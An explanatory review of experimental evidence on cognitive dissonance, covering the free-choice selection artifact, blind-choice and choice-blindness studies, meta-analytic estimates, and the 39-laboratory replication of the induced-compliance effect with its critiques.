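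Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, had some participants rate snacks while choosing between them. All 178 participants rated 100 snacks from 1 to 100, chose one snack from each of 50 pairs, and then rated the snacks again. One group chose in the usual way, by clicking on a snack. A second group rated both snacks on sliders before clicking on one. A third group only used the sliders, and the snack they rated higher counted as their choice.

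When people chose, their ratings had already spread by 4.0 points in the second group and 6.5 in the third. By the final ratings, the spread had shrunk to about 2 points, the same as in the group without sliders. Lee and Holyoak think people exaggerate the difference while deciding, which makes the decision easier, and that part of the exaggeration then fades. This might explain some of the excess spread in Lee and Pezzulo's simulations, which measure spread at the moment of choice.

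The 6.5 points in the third group are weaker evidence than they seem, because the chosen snack was by definition the one with the higher slider. If two snacks had equal first ratings, any careless difference between the sliders would count as positive spread and would tend to disappear at the next rating. People may also have separated the sliders on purpose to make sure their choice registered, as Lee and Holyoak point out. The 4.0 points in the second group are better evidence because those participants made a separate choice, but they could have made up their minds before they touched the sliders. A defender of Festinger could then say that the silent decision was the commitment and that the ratings followed it.

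The theories also differ on how confidence relates to changes in ratings. In dissonance theory, a person who doubts her choice has more conflict to relieve, so she should change her ratings more. In refinement theory, the change in her estimates makes the choice easier, so more spread should go with more confidence and a faster response. Lee and Holyoak found the pattern predicted by refinement theory among choices with equally close first ratings. This favors refinement, but not decisively, because people reported their confidence after choosing, when relieving dissonance could already have made them more confident.

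In *Hard Decisions Shape the Neural Coding of Preferences* (2019), Voigt, Murawski and colleagues looked in the brain for signs of the change. Their participants bid up to $4 for each of 292 snacks, chose between pairs of them inside a brain scanner, and bid again. They knew they might get to buy a snack they had chosen. In the hard pairs, the two bids differed on average by less than a cent. To control for the artifact, half the pairs came up only after the second round of bids. The analysis included 22 of the 30 people recruited.

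Activity in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the precuneus during hard decisions predicted how participants' bids would later change. How long they looked at each snack while deciding also predicted these changes. Voigt and colleagues conclude that people update their preferences as they decide.

The imaging can't time the change precisely. The scanner took an image every 2.2 seconds, and the blood-flow signal it records lags several seconds behind brain activity, so thoughts just before a choice are hard to separate from thoughts just after it. Eye movements are easier to time, but people may look longer at a snack they already like better. Izuma and Murayama also warned that item-by-item changes in ratings are a very crude measure of real preference change. Voigt and colleagues used this kind of measure, subtracting each snack's first bid from its second, to find brain activity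 that predicted the change.

Participants' behavior showed preference changes only for choices they remembered. If deliberation had already changed what a snack was worth to them, it is unclear why they would need to remember choosing it. Perhaps they remembered the choices they had thought about most. Or perhaps, as Bem would have said, they recalled taking the snack and inferred that they liked it.

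### Telling refinement from noise

Refinement theory and the artifact explanation both assume that people's first ratings contain errors. Chen and Risen needed only errors in how people answer. Refinement theorists add that people don't know exactly how much they like something. If deliberation only gives a person a better estimate of how much she already likes something, her ratings will change as the artifact explanation implies without any change in her liking. Lee and Pezzulo accept this, so their account needs deliberation to bring in a new consideration for liking to change, such as health in a choice between chocolate and an orange.

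Much of the evidence for refinement fits the artifact equally well. Someone who likes a toaster far more than her first rating shows will pick it quickly and confidently, so the artifact should also produce more spread after fast, confident choices. People who are unsure of their ratings probably give noisier ones, which can enlarge the artifact. Disparity could matter for the same reason, because if people vary from one occasion to the next in how much weight they give to health, their ratings will be least reliable for pairs in which one snack is much healthier.

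Lee and Holyoak's 2023 data contain a better test. They took their pairs from an earlier study, so the pairs weren't selected for having close ratings in the new one. If tastes were fixed and the ratings before and after the choice were equally noisy, choices that agreed with only one rating should agree with the first as often as the second. But 9% of choices agreed with only the second rating, and 6% with only the first. Steady drift in tastes can't easily explain the difference, because the choices came midway between the ratings. However, people may have used the scale more carefully the second time, and dissonance theory also implies that later ratings should fit the choice better.

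A third round of ratings would help distinguish refinement from the artifact. If people refine their preferences while choosing, their second and third ratings should agree more closely than their first and second, and this increase should be larger for snacks they had to choose between than for snacks they only rated. The artifact gives no reason to expect that difference. Researchers could also randomly assign how long people deliberate. In a 2026 conference abstract, Münch, at the University of Mannheim, addresses the prediction that deliberation enlarges coherence shifts and describes the causes of their size as still unclear. Dissonance theory doesn't obviously imply that extra time before the decision should increase the spread.

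Lee and Holyoak think that rating something twice already refines the estimate a little. If so, some of the spread in Chen and Risen's control group, which chooses last, is refinement, and subtracting it removes part of the effect that researchers are trying to measure.

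## Does choosing still change preferences once the artifact is removed?

Chen and Risen's control group, which chooses only after rating everything twice, is one of four remedies for the selection artifact that they set out in a 2010 review. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) summarizes the four: a researcher can get everyone to make the same choice, control for what the choice reveals, keep the choice from revealing anything, or decide which choice each person makes.

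### Four remedies and their costs

Induced compliance experiments need nearly all participants to agree, because a choice that everyone makes can't sort people by taste. It is harder to get nearly everyone to make the same choice between two products without pressure. Nearly all students would take a new toaster over a broken one, but that choice would leave them nothing to justify and little to think about.

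To control for what the choice reveals, researchers can run a second group in the rate-rate-choose order and subtract its spread from that of the group that chose between ratings. They can then make the choice as realistic as they like, but they need many more participants. Comparing two groups of 100 each is about as precise as comparing one group of 50 with zero.

Researchers hide the options so that the choice can't reveal what people already preferred. In a blind choice, people think they have picked something, but they could not see it, so their taste can't have guided them. This usually takes some deception, and people may not regard a blind pick as a choice at all.

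Researchers can add the random assignment that the free-choice paradigm normally lacks by controlling which option each person chooses. Risen and Chen pointed out that they must do this without changing the preference directly. An advertisement for the toaster might get more students to choose it, but it might also make them like it more. *Does choice change preferences?*, a large preregistered online experiment, instead used payoffs to make one option objectively better, so people who wanted the money followed a randomly assigned pattern of choices. But such choices are easy, and dissonance theory predicts little preference change after an easy choice.

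### Subtracting the artifact

In Chen and Risen's two experiments, ratings spread more in the standard order than in the control order, but neither difference was statistically significant. Keise Izuma and colleagues used the same control in a brain-imaging experiment in 2010. Ratings spread further when people chose before the second rating than after it, and activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to reward, followed much the same pattern. But Izuma and Murayama later acknowledged that the difference in ratings was significant only by a one-tailed test, which halves the p-value by ignoring differences in the unexpected direction.

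*Choice both affects and reflects preferences* (Coppin et al., 2014) reports experiments in Geneva that used both orders with faces and odors. After choosing between two similarly pleasant odors, people rated the rejected one lower than the artifact would explain. Ratings of the chosen odor showed no such effect, and neither did ratings of faces. The results support the title, but they show only one of four possible effects (on chosen and rejected items, for each kind of material). If choosing did nothing, four independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time. Coppin et al. describe the effect on rejected odors as robust, so it may be stronger than that comparison suggests.

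Subtracting the control order's artifact gives the wrong answer if people choose less carefully in one order than in the other. In the example of the toaster and the lamp, the artifact was 1.2 points. If tired students in the control order pick the better item only 70% of the time instead of 80%, their artifact is 0.8 points, and subtracting it leaves 0.4 points that look like an effect of choosing. In one follow-up by Tali Sharot and colleagues, the control choice came three years after the first session, and Izuma and Murayama point out that nobody knows how such a delay affects the noise.

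In 2012, Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tried to avoid both the control group and the deception. Their participants rated 80 items. The experimenters then took two items that a participant had rated equally and paired the first with an item rated higher and the second with an item rated lower. When asked to choose from each pair, most people rejected the first item and chose the second, without comparing the two. When they rated the items again, they tended to rate the rejected item lower than the chosen one.

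Izuma and Murayama object that this procedure reintroduced the artifact. Alós-Ferrer's group dropped cases in which someone made an unexpected choice, but people who chose an item rated 5 over one rated 7 probably liked the 5 more than their rating showed. Dropping them leaves "rejected" items that people liked less than the ratings suggest. However, the group also ran an analysis that kept everyone and counted the first 5 as rejected whatever the person chose. The difference was still significant, and selection can't explain it. Because this analysis mislabels some items, it can't show how large the effect is. It also doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that an item looks worse after appearing next to a better one, whether or not anybody chooses.

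### Choosing without seeing the options

Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, told 21 people that the study was about subliminal decisions, and showed them an article on the subject from the same laboratory to make this believable. The participants imagined spending next year's vacation at each of 80 destinations and rated how happy they would be, from 1 to 6. They then made a series of choices between pairs of destinations that they thought flashed on the screen for two thousandths of a second, too briefly to read. Only strings of symbols actually appeared. After participants pressed a button for the side they preferred, the computer revealed two names, such as Greece and Thailand, with a star above the one they had supposedly chosen. The pairs that mattered were the roughly three-quarters in which the participant had first given both destinations the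 same rating.

When the participants rated the destinations again, their ratings of the chosen ones had risen slightly (p < 0.03), and their ratings of the rejected ones had not changed. Sharot and colleagues also ran two experiments, with 19 and 20 people, in which a computer openly picked the destination and the participants only pressed a button to confirm which one it was. Ratings didn't change reliably in either. The second experiment used the strings of symbols again, because such strings often stand for swear words and might have added emotion to the first group's choices.

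The statistics are less firm than the abstract suggests. In the blind-choice group, the comparison between chosen and rejected destinations, which corresponds to the spreading of alternatives, fell short of significance (p < 0.1). To show that the effect depended on people choosing for themselves, Sharot and colleagues analyzed all 60 participants together. The rating changes were best explained by whether a destination had been selected and whether the participant had selected it (p < 0.01). But they used a stepwise procedure, which tries several explanations and keeps the one that fits best, making a small p-value more likely.

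Participants who saw through the story would have had no reason to change their ratings, so they should make the effect smaller and are probably not the main worry. Participants who believed the story are harder to interpret. They thought their minds had registered the names unconsciously, so when the star appeared above Greece, they could sensibly conclude that some part of them preferred Greece. Sharot and colleagues accept that Bem's theory explains the result as well as Festinger's does. Value refinement explains it less easily, since nobody could think about the options before picking one.

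Louisa Egan, Paul Bloom and Laurie Santos used blind choice in the same year to correct a flaw in their earlier work with children and capuchin monkeys. The children chose between objects they couldn't see. The monkeys seemed to choose for themselves, but the experimenter had already decided what they would get. Preferences shifted in both cases, but not when the experimenter openly did the choosing. Izuma and Murayama accept the blind choices but criticize how Egan's group measured preferences afterward. They object that the children's later choice was also blind, so it could hardly show what they liked, and that the monkeys' preferences were measured over ten further choices, any of which might have changed them again. The second objection seems to concern the size of the effect more than its existence. A preference that developed by chance during those ten choices would favor the rejected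 object as often as the chosen one, although with only a few monkeys these chance preferences might not cancel out.

The economist Steinar Holden argued in 2013 that a blind pick between two nearly equal things is too far from an ordinary decision to count as a choice. This is a problem for predicting what car buyers will do, but less of one for finding a cause, because if merely believing that you picked Greece makes you like it more, the same belief probably has some effect after ordinary choices. Alós-Ferrer and Shi treat the blind-choice result as a reason to doubt the case against the older experiments. But Chen and Risen never claimed that choosing has no effect, and a small effect of blind choice doesn't show how much of the spread in the older experiments came from choosing.

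### Being handed the rejected face

Johansson and colleagues let people see the options and choose normally, then misled them about what they had chosen. Forty participants, mostly students, pointed to the face they found more attractive in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. For six pairs, the experimenter slid what was supposedly the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of those six, the experimenter had used a card trick to swap in the rejected face. The participant then rated both faces from 1 to 10. Later everyone chose between the same pairs again, without tricks, and finally rated all the faces one at a time.

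Participants noticed the switch at once in 11% of the 120 cases and during the first rating in another 9%. In a further 13%, they said at the end that something had seemed odd. In the remaining two-thirds, they accepted the face they had rejected and explained why they preferred it. This failure to notice is called choice blindness.

| | No switch | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the same face the second time | 93% | 57% |
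| First ratings: original choice minus rejected face | 1.49 | −0.35 |
| Final ratings: original choice minus rejected face | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The selection artifact can't produce this result. The trick affected a random half of the six pairs, so the face a participant defended was as likely to be the one she had rejected as the one she had preferred. Johansson and colleagues checked this by sorting the cases by whether the participant was handed the left or the right face. The final ratings favored the face she was handed, with a Cohen's d of 0.73.

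They contrast this figure with Izuma and Murayama's average of 0.26 for other studies without the artifact. The comparison is shaky because they calculated their d from 240 separate cases, six from each of 40 participants. d usually uses the spread of scores across people, which differs from the spread across cases. Treating six answers from one person as if they came from six people also makes the p-values too small.

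A participant who has to explain her choice of a face also looks at it for longer, and people tend to like things more as they become familiar with them. A second experiment, with 40 new participants, tested whether familiarity explained the effect. Half went through the card trick without the ratings. They repeated their original choice in 83% of ordinary cases and 62% of switched ones, a drop of about 22 percentage points. The other half looked at either the chosen or the rejected face for ten seconds, without being misled about which it was. They repeated their choice in 88% of cases after seeing the chosen face and 78% after seeing the rejected one, a drop of 10 points that was not significant.

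Johansson and colleagues conclude that familiarity can't be the mechanism, mainly because 62% is significantly lower than 78%. But the card-trick group was also less consistent when there was no trick, so it is fairer to compare the two drops. They differ by 12 points, which could easily be chance with 60 cases behind each percentage. Familiarity might therefore account for nearly half of the effect.

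Participants might also have noticed the switch and played along. Johansson and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which people's pupils widened when they reported a switch but not when they seemed to have missed one. Pupils usually widen in surprise, so this is fairly good evidence against pretending. The researchers also argue that the unnoticed cases were genuine because participants went back to their original choice in only 44% of them, compared with 82% of the cases in which they had noticed the switch. This argument is weaker, because people with a strong preference are probably more likely both to notice a switch and to stick to their choice.

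Johansson and colleagues favor self-perception over dissonance, partly because participants' pupils showed no sign of conflict. But dissonance theory doesn't require extra conflict when a switch goes unnoticed. Someone who hasn't noticed it should feel about as much tension as someone who really chose that face, and the pupils were the same in both cases. The result is harder for value refinement to explain. Whatever thinking participants did before pointing should have favored the face they pointed to, yet many later preferred the other one. Johansson and colleagues infer that what matters is believing one made a choice, not the choice itself. They can't say how much of the effect came from that belief and how much from having to give reasons for the supposed choice.

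### Holden's stickers and other null results

In *How Prevalent is Post-Decision Dissonance?*, Holden (2009) redesigned the sticker experiment that Egan, Santos and Bloom first ran in 2007. He tested 43 children aged four and five at preschools in Oslo. Each child sorted up to 30 foam stickers under five faces, from sad to very happy, and Holden put stickers from under the same face into groups of three. As in the original, the child chose between two of the three stickers, then between the rejected one and the third. Before each choice, however, the experimenter asked whether the child liked the two stickers equally or one of them more. Chosen stickers went into an envelope for the child to take home.

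In 223 cases the child named a favorite both times. By Chen and Risen's reasoning, children should pick C two-thirds of the time if their tastes are fixed and they always take the sticker they like better. They picked it in 64.6% of these cases (95% confidence interval 58.2% to 70.9%), so there was no sign that rejecting a sticker had made them like it less.

In another 86 cases the child said at first that A and B were equally good. Fixed tastes should then lead to C half the time, and the children picked it 60.5% of the time (49.9% to 71.0%, p = 0.052). Holden calls this potential but weak evidence of a change. A child might say "the same" when the difference is small and still tend to pick the sticker she slightly prefers, in which case the expected rate is above 50%. He kept both conclusions in a later version, *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*

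The first result is weaker evidence for no effect than it looks. Sagarin and Skowronski pointed out that children's choices are unreliable too, which makes two-thirds too high a benchmark. Fixed tastes would produce exactly 64.6% only if the children took the sticker they like better about 97% of the time. If they did so only 80% of the time, the expected rate would be below the confidence interval. Holden thought they would be very reliable, since each had just told the experimenter which sticker was better. That is plausible within a single choice, but a child's liking for the rejected sticker could still waver before the next choice. His experiment is evidence against a large effect of rejection among children who know what they want, but it can't rule out a small one.

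In a 2021 study, *Computational modeling of choice-induced preference change*, 48 participants gave about the same ratings to items they had chosen often and items they had chosen less often (p > 0.75). People usually choose what they like, so the items they choose often should get higher ratings even if choosing doesn't change preferences. Because even that difference did not appear, it is more likely that the ratings and choices measured different things, and the result is not good evidence against choice-induced preference change.

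### The pooled estimates

Single experiments with 20 or 40 people can't measure a small effect precisely. A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Izuma and Murayama pooled four results: Chen and Risen's two experiments, the brain-imaging study by Izuma's group, and the blind-choice experiment by Sharot and colleagues. The average d was 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies, by Jared Kenworthy and colleagues, had put the effect at 0.61 (0.55 to 0.66). On these figures, the effect is less than half as large once the artifact is removed.

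The four results agreed closely. Q, a common measure of disagreement between studies, averages about 3 when four studies differ only by chance, and here it was 0.6 (p = 0.89). But with four small studies, the test could detect only large disagreements. Izuma and Murayama also needed the correlation between the blind-choice experiment's two conditions but didn't have it, so they used the one from the brain-imaging study.

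Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies (2,191 participants in total) that all corrected for the artifact in some way. They found an average d of 0.40, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49. Publication bias inflates such averages, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't. They analyzed the data in several ways, including a Bayesian one, and found no evidence that this bias explained the result.

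The two estimates are compatible, since their intervals overlap, and the larger meta-analysis deserves more weight. But its interval reflects only how precisely the average is known, not how much the effect varies between situations. Coppin et al. found an effect for odors and none for faces with the same procedure, so a researcher who repeats one of these experiments with new materials may not get 0.40.

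The experiments also differ in which option people came to see differently. The blind-choice experiment found only increased liking for the chosen destination, while the Geneva experiment found only decreased liking for the rejected odor. Festinger's theory allows either result but doesn't predict when each should occur. If the effect were large and well measured, the pattern would probably be clearer by now.

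Averaging doesn't correct errors that many studies share. Careless choices in the control order would make the pooled effect too large, while any refinement from rating things twice would make it too small. Nobody has shown which error is bigger or whether they cancel out.

The evidence on publication bias is reassuring but limited. The 43 studies had about 51 participants each. With two equal groups and a true effect of 0.40, a study of that size would reach significance only about 30% of the time, though studies that compare each person with themselves can do better. A complete record should therefore contain many nonsignificant results. Statistical checks can detect a shortage of them, but these checks are not very sensitive, and they often miss cases in which researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that worked. A better test would be a preregistered experiment run in many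 laboratories, like the one Vaidis and colleagues organized for induced compliance. Decades of published successes did not guarantee a significant result in that experiment.

Choosing probably still changes preferences once the artifact is removed, but this effect is smaller and less certain than the total spreading of alternatives, which Lee and Pezzulo call "a robust phenomenon" and to which the artifact contributes. The best estimate is a d of about 0.4, though the true average could well be nearer 0.25. In Chen and Risen's second experiment, a d of 0.38 corresponded to one extra place of spread in a ranking of 15 art prints. With a d of 0.40, a randomly picked person who has chosen will show more spread than a randomly picked person from the control group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The effect is likely to be real because experiments with quite different weaknesses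 point the same way. Tired choosers in the control order can't explain the blind-choice result, and subliminal perception can't plausibly explain the odor result.

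## Does freedom to refuse matter when people argue against their own view?

Dissonance theory implies that students who oppose higher tuition but write an essay in favor of it will move further toward that position if they feel free to refuse, because they can't blame the instructions for what they wrote. Researchers randomly assign the freedom to refuse, and nearly everyone writes the essay, so the selection artifact is not much of a problem here.

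Festinger's original theory was about conflicting thoughts in general. Brehm and Arthur Cohen made choice central in 1962, partly to set dissonance apart from rival explanations, and many psychologists came to regard choice as necessary for dissonance. Cooper and Fazio's version, which emphasizes responsibility, also depends on choice.

### Large effects from small groups

The older evidence for this prediction looked strong. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Jared Kenworthy and colleagues found an average d of 0.81 for induced compliance, larger than for the other dissonance procedures they compared. In 2014, Kim and colleagues found a smaller average, which Vaidis and colleagues convert to a d of 0.51.

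Some single experiments gave far larger effects. In 1983 Croyle and Cooper recruited 30 students who opposed a campus alcohol ban. Ten wrote in favor of the ban after hearing that they could refuse, ten did so under instruction, and ten freely wrote against it. The first group's attitudes changed more than those of the other two, with a d of 2.40 (95% confidence interval 1.40 to 3.37), almost five times Kim's average.

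Groups of ten people were normal in these experiments. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) collected 104 studies in which people wrote against their own view and researchers varied how much choice they had. Excluding the 2024 replication, the median was 13.5 people per condition. The table gives the average group size for some experiments that featured in the debate between dissonance and self-perception.

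| Experiments | People per condition |
|---|---|
| Linder, Cooper and Jones, 1967 (two experiments) | 11 and 10 |
| Bem and McConnell, 1970 | 16 |
| Zanna and Cooper, 1974 (the pill) | 10 |
| Fazio, Zanna and Cooper, 1977 | 8 |
| Croyle and Cooper, 1983 (two experiments) | 10 and 10 |
| Elliot and Devine, 1994 (two experiments) | 10 and 24 |
| Harmon-Jones and colleagues, 1996 (two experiments) | 10 and 11 |
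| Vaidis and colleagues, 2024 | 1,274 |

With 13 or 14 people in each of two groups, a difference is significant only if the observed d is about 0.8 or more. If the true effect were 0.51, roughly three in four experiments of that size would miss it, and those that detected it would overestimate it. So if journals mostly published significant results, the averages in the meta-analyses are too high. Sleegers and colleagues calculate that an experiment needs 86 people per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.43, a typical effect in social psychology. The largest of the older studies had 70. None of the older researchers had preregistered their analysis, which is unsurprising for the 1970s but leaves room for selective reporting.

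Researchers also used to exclude participants who refused to write or who included an argument for their own side, sometimes around a fifth of a group. This raises the same problem as Festinger and Carlsmith's exclusions. If the high-choice group loses more of the strongest opponents because refusing is easier there, it will look more persuaded than it was.

### The same experiment in 39 laboratories

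Vaidis and colleagues kept the outline of Croyle and Cooper's experiment and changed the parts they considered weak. In 37 of the 39 laboratories, students rated several possible university policies at least a week beforehand. When they came in, they read that a university committee was considering a substantial tuition increase and already had enough arguments against it. The instructions asked them to write only arguments in favor, which would go straight to the committee. (Two laboratories used other proposals, namely harder exams in Bergen and 6 a.m. classes in Tehran.)

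Each student then called the experimenter over. In the low-choice condition, the experimenter told the student to begin. In the high-choice condition, the experimenter said that taking part was completely voluntary, asked whether the student was willing, and handed over a form to sign. The form stated that students would get their payment or course credit whether or not they wrote. Students had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs.

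A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other topics that future committees should look into. This improved on the usual design, which has only low-choice students as a comparison. Low-choice students may still feel some dissonance because they contradict themselves, which students writing a neutral essay don't do. Croyle and Cooper's third group had argued for their own side, which might have strengthened their opinion. The experimenters knew who had a choice, but not which of the high-choice students were writing for the tuition increase.

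The laboratories recruited 4,898 students in 19 countries. Vaidis and colleagues excluded students who had guessed the study's purpose, as well as those who had little reason to care about the university's fees because they would not be there the following year. They also dropped one laboratory that had lost more than half its participants. That left 3,822 students for the main analysis, more than twice the 1,760 needed for a 95% chance of detecting small effects in all four main comparisons.

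| | High choice, essay for the policy | Low choice, essay for the policy | High choice, neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Attitude to the policy beforehand (1 to 9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Attitude afterwards | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change, among students asked both times | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
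| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

High-choice students felt about two points freer than low-choice students, but their attitudes ended up no more favorable. The groups barely differed in final attitudes (d = −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04) or in attitude change (d = 0.02, −0.07 to 0.11), and only the second difference was in the predicted direction. Even the top of the second interval is only about a fifth of Kim's average, so a shortage of participants can't explain the result.

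The predicted effect still did not appear after excluding students who refused or argued for the wrong side. The exclusions removed 11% of the high-choice group and 6% of the low-choice group, and changed the difference in final attitudes from −0.06 to +0.03 points. Selective dropout should shift the result in this direction, but the shift is too small to account for the effects in the older literature. Results did not differ significantly between laboratories (p = 0.07), some of which had produced the classic effect before.

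The content of the essay did matter. Students who freely wrote in favor of the policy ended up more favorable to it than students who wrote a neutral essay (d = 0.26, 0.18 to 0.34). But the neutral group also moved up by about half a point, perhaps because they too had read that a committee was considering the increase, so the essay accounts for only about half of the one-point change. The students who had argued for higher tuition were still firmly against it, averaging 2.60 on a nine-point scale.

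Writing in favor of the policy also made students more uncomfortable and more conflicted, whether or not they had a choice. But within the high-choice group, students who felt worse were less favorable to the policy afterward. The gap in attitude between the high-choice and neutral groups grew from 0.46 to 0.51 points when Vaidis and colleagues adjusted for discomfort, and to 0.63 when they adjusted for conflict. If these feelings had caused the change in attitude, adjusting for them should have narrowed the gap. This result counts against dissonance theory, but not decisively, because students reported their feelings after giving their attitude. Those who had changed their minds may have already felt better and remembered the writing as less unpleasant.

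### Were the low-choice students free after all?

In a commentary that Sleegers and colleagues answer, Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that the low-choice group's average of 4.44 was close to the middle of the scale and higher than in the earlier studies they looked at. If these students felt moderately free, they may have felt dissonance and changed their attitudes because of it. The experiment would then have compared two groups that both felt dissonance, so similar results would be unsurprising.

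Students might feel freer now than in 1983, partly because researchers tell them in consent forms that they can leave at any time. Pauer, Linne and Erb suggest that everyday experiences of choice, such as accepting cookies on websites, may also contribute.

Sleegers and colleagues checked a larger set of 61 studies that reported perceived choice. Average perceived choice in their own low-choice group was high by comparison, but it was higher still in nine of the studies, whose researchers had nonetheless interpreted their results as supporting dissonance theory. The objection could therefore have been raised earlier, against those studies, but it may still be right. If the older positive results were partly due to chance, these nine don't show that the effect still occurs when low-choice students feel fairly free.

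A better reply uses the spread of the ratings. The low-choice students' answers had a standard deviation of 2.78, which is more than if they had been scattered evenly over the nine points. So although their average was near the middle, many of them felt they had almost no choice. Suppose that people change their attitude only if they feel freer than some threshold, and that 65% of the high-choice group and 35% of the low-choice group were above it. These shares are a rough guess based on the averages and spreads. If being above the threshold had an effect of 0.51, the two groups should have differed by 0.30 × 0.51, or about 0.15. Neither confidence interval includes a difference that large.

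The objection still holds if attitude change requires so little felt freedom that almost everyone in both groups had enough. Researchers disagree about whether attitude change rises steadily with felt freedom or appears all at once above a threshold, and they would need to test more than two levels of choice to find out. But if the threshold is that low, the usual instructions no longer create a low-choice condition, at least for students who have just signed a consent form.

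### Why the correlation is weak evidence

In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalyzed the same data by how free each student reported feeling, regardless of the instructions the student had received. Students who wrote in favor of the policy moved toward it only if they reported high freedom. Sleegers and colleagues note that among students who wrote a neutral essay, those who felt freer were less favorable to the policy. Pauer and colleagues conclude that perceived choice is crucial after all, as the theory says.

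Nobody assigned students to feel free, so the strength of their opinions could explain both how free they felt and how much their attitudes changed. A student who hates the idea of higher tuition may feel pushed into writing for it and also keep that opinion, while one who doesn't care much may feel no pressure and shift easily. Sleegers and colleagues also mention that people who generally feel in control of their lives may find it easier to revise their opinions. Finally, students rated their freedom after giving their attitude, so someone who had come to see merit in the increase might then have remembered writing the essay gladly.

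Random assignment avoids all these problems, and the result is different. The instructions raised students' ratings of how free they felt by about two points. If each point made a student even 0.1 points more favorable, the high-choice group should have ended up 0.2 points above the low-choice group. It ended up 0.06 points below, and the upper end of the confidence interval was only about 0.08 points above. Pauer and colleagues could reply that hearing "it's completely up to you" changes what students say about their freedom more than how free they feel. That is possible, but the same would then be true of the older experiments, which used much the same sentence.

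They acknowledge that their analysis was also exploratory. Dissonance theory doesn't explain why students who felt freer to decline a neutral essay were less favorable to higher tuition. Some other trait probably links the two answers in that group, and it may link them in the other groups too.

### What a failed replication can show

Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones gave several other reasons why the replication might have missed a real effect. Most laboratories ran it during the pandemic, so students could have blamed any tension on masks and distancing, much as Zanna and Cooper's students blamed the pill. An experimenter in one training video seemed nervous, which might have had the same result. The essays may have been too long. And students did an unrelated task first, which could have made the tuition question seem less important.

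Sleegers and colleagues answer each point, some more convincingly than others. Masks had been routine for almost a year in most places, and one experimenter can't explain the results from 39 laboratories. Three paragraphs in five minutes is not long, and Croyle and Cooper had asked for "strong and forceful arguments". If a few minutes on an unrelated task can remove dissonance, it should hardly ever occur in everyday life, where people often turn from one task to another. Sleegers and colleagues also argue that if the pandemic had absorbed students' tension, the essay would not have changed attitudes either. That holds only if the essay worked through dissonance. If students found some of their own arguments convincing, attributing their tension to the masks would have removed the effect of choice but not the effect of writing.

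Cyrus-Lai, Tierney and Uhlmann wrote a commentary on what to conclude when a classic finding fails to replicate, drawing on evidence from other replication projects, according to a summary by Sleegers and colleagues. When findings have failed to replicate, the results have varied little from site to site, which makes it harder to argue, as defenders often do, that an effect depends on subtle features of the setting. Researchers with longer publication records have been no better at reproducing effects, which weakens the defense that the replicators lacked skill.

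This evidence is about failed replications in general, so it makes the usual excuses less plausible here but doesn't rule any of them out. Running the same procedure in 39 laboratories protects against a careless experimenter or an odd group of students, but not against a flaw in the procedure, which all 39 would share. The best safeguard against such a flaw was that experts, including people who study dissonance, reviewed and approved the design and the analysis before the laboratories collected any data.

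Sleegers and colleagues agree that they have not disproved dissonance theory, because they tested only one procedure. They are more worried that no result could disprove it. A student who doesn't change her attitude may have attributed her tension to something else or decided that the issue was trivial, and the theory allows for both. If defenders now claim that the effect also requires short essays, calm experimenters and no prior task, they should state those conditions before the next experiment. For now, telling people they may refuse seems to have little or no effect on their attitudes under conditions that specialists considered suitable, and the earlier estimates appear to have been much too high.

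### Work since the replication

The argument has continued, mostly without new experiments of this kind. As of August 2026, the FLoRA Replication Atlas, an online index of replications, listed no attempt to repeat the study by Vaidis and colleagues, although the index carries a warning that it may have missed some. In 2025 Harmon-Jones, Harmon-Jones and three colleagues published recommendations for laboratory experiments under the title "Valid replications require valid methods". A post on the blog Replication Index, *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods—And Originals Don’t?*, objects that the original studies should be held to the same standard, which is reasonable given how few people took part in them. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a preprint, examines evidence from outside the laboratory, such as studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing.

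*Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* is a planned reanalysis of the replication data. It will test whether arguing against one's own view, particularly by choice, has a stronger effect in more individualistic countries and among people with a more independent self-construal, who define themselves more by their own traits than by their ties to others. Earlier comparisons of this sort mostly used the free-choice paradigm and so had the same problems. The replication data cover 18 countries after exclusions, and students filled in a self-construal questionnaire at the end. In November 2025, the abstract still had blanks for the results.

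The overall effect of choice will remain close to zero whatever the analysis shows, so if choice increases attitude change among independent students, it must have almost no effect on attitude change among the rest, or even reduce it. Results did not differ significantly between laboratories, which makes a large cultural difference unlikely. But students within one country also differ in how they see themselves, so comparing laboratories could have missed a smaller pattern.

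Unlike the students, the language model GPT-4o shifted its stated attitude to Vladimir Putin more when it had ostensibly chosen which essay to write, a finding that Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) defend in *Reply to Cummins et al*. Their critics attribute the difference to the text already in the model's context. Whatever the cause, the result is not evidence about people.

### Why the essays changed attitudes at all

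The half-point effect of writing in favor of the policy still needs an explanation. Sleegers, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, said that the effect "tends to support the core hypothesis" of dissonance theory. On this view, contradicting yourself is enough to create dissonance, and researchers were wrong for decades to insist that choice was necessary. Harmon-Jones's action-based model also treats inconsistency as the main source of dissonance. The extra discomfort and conflict among students who wrote in favor of the policy fit this account well.

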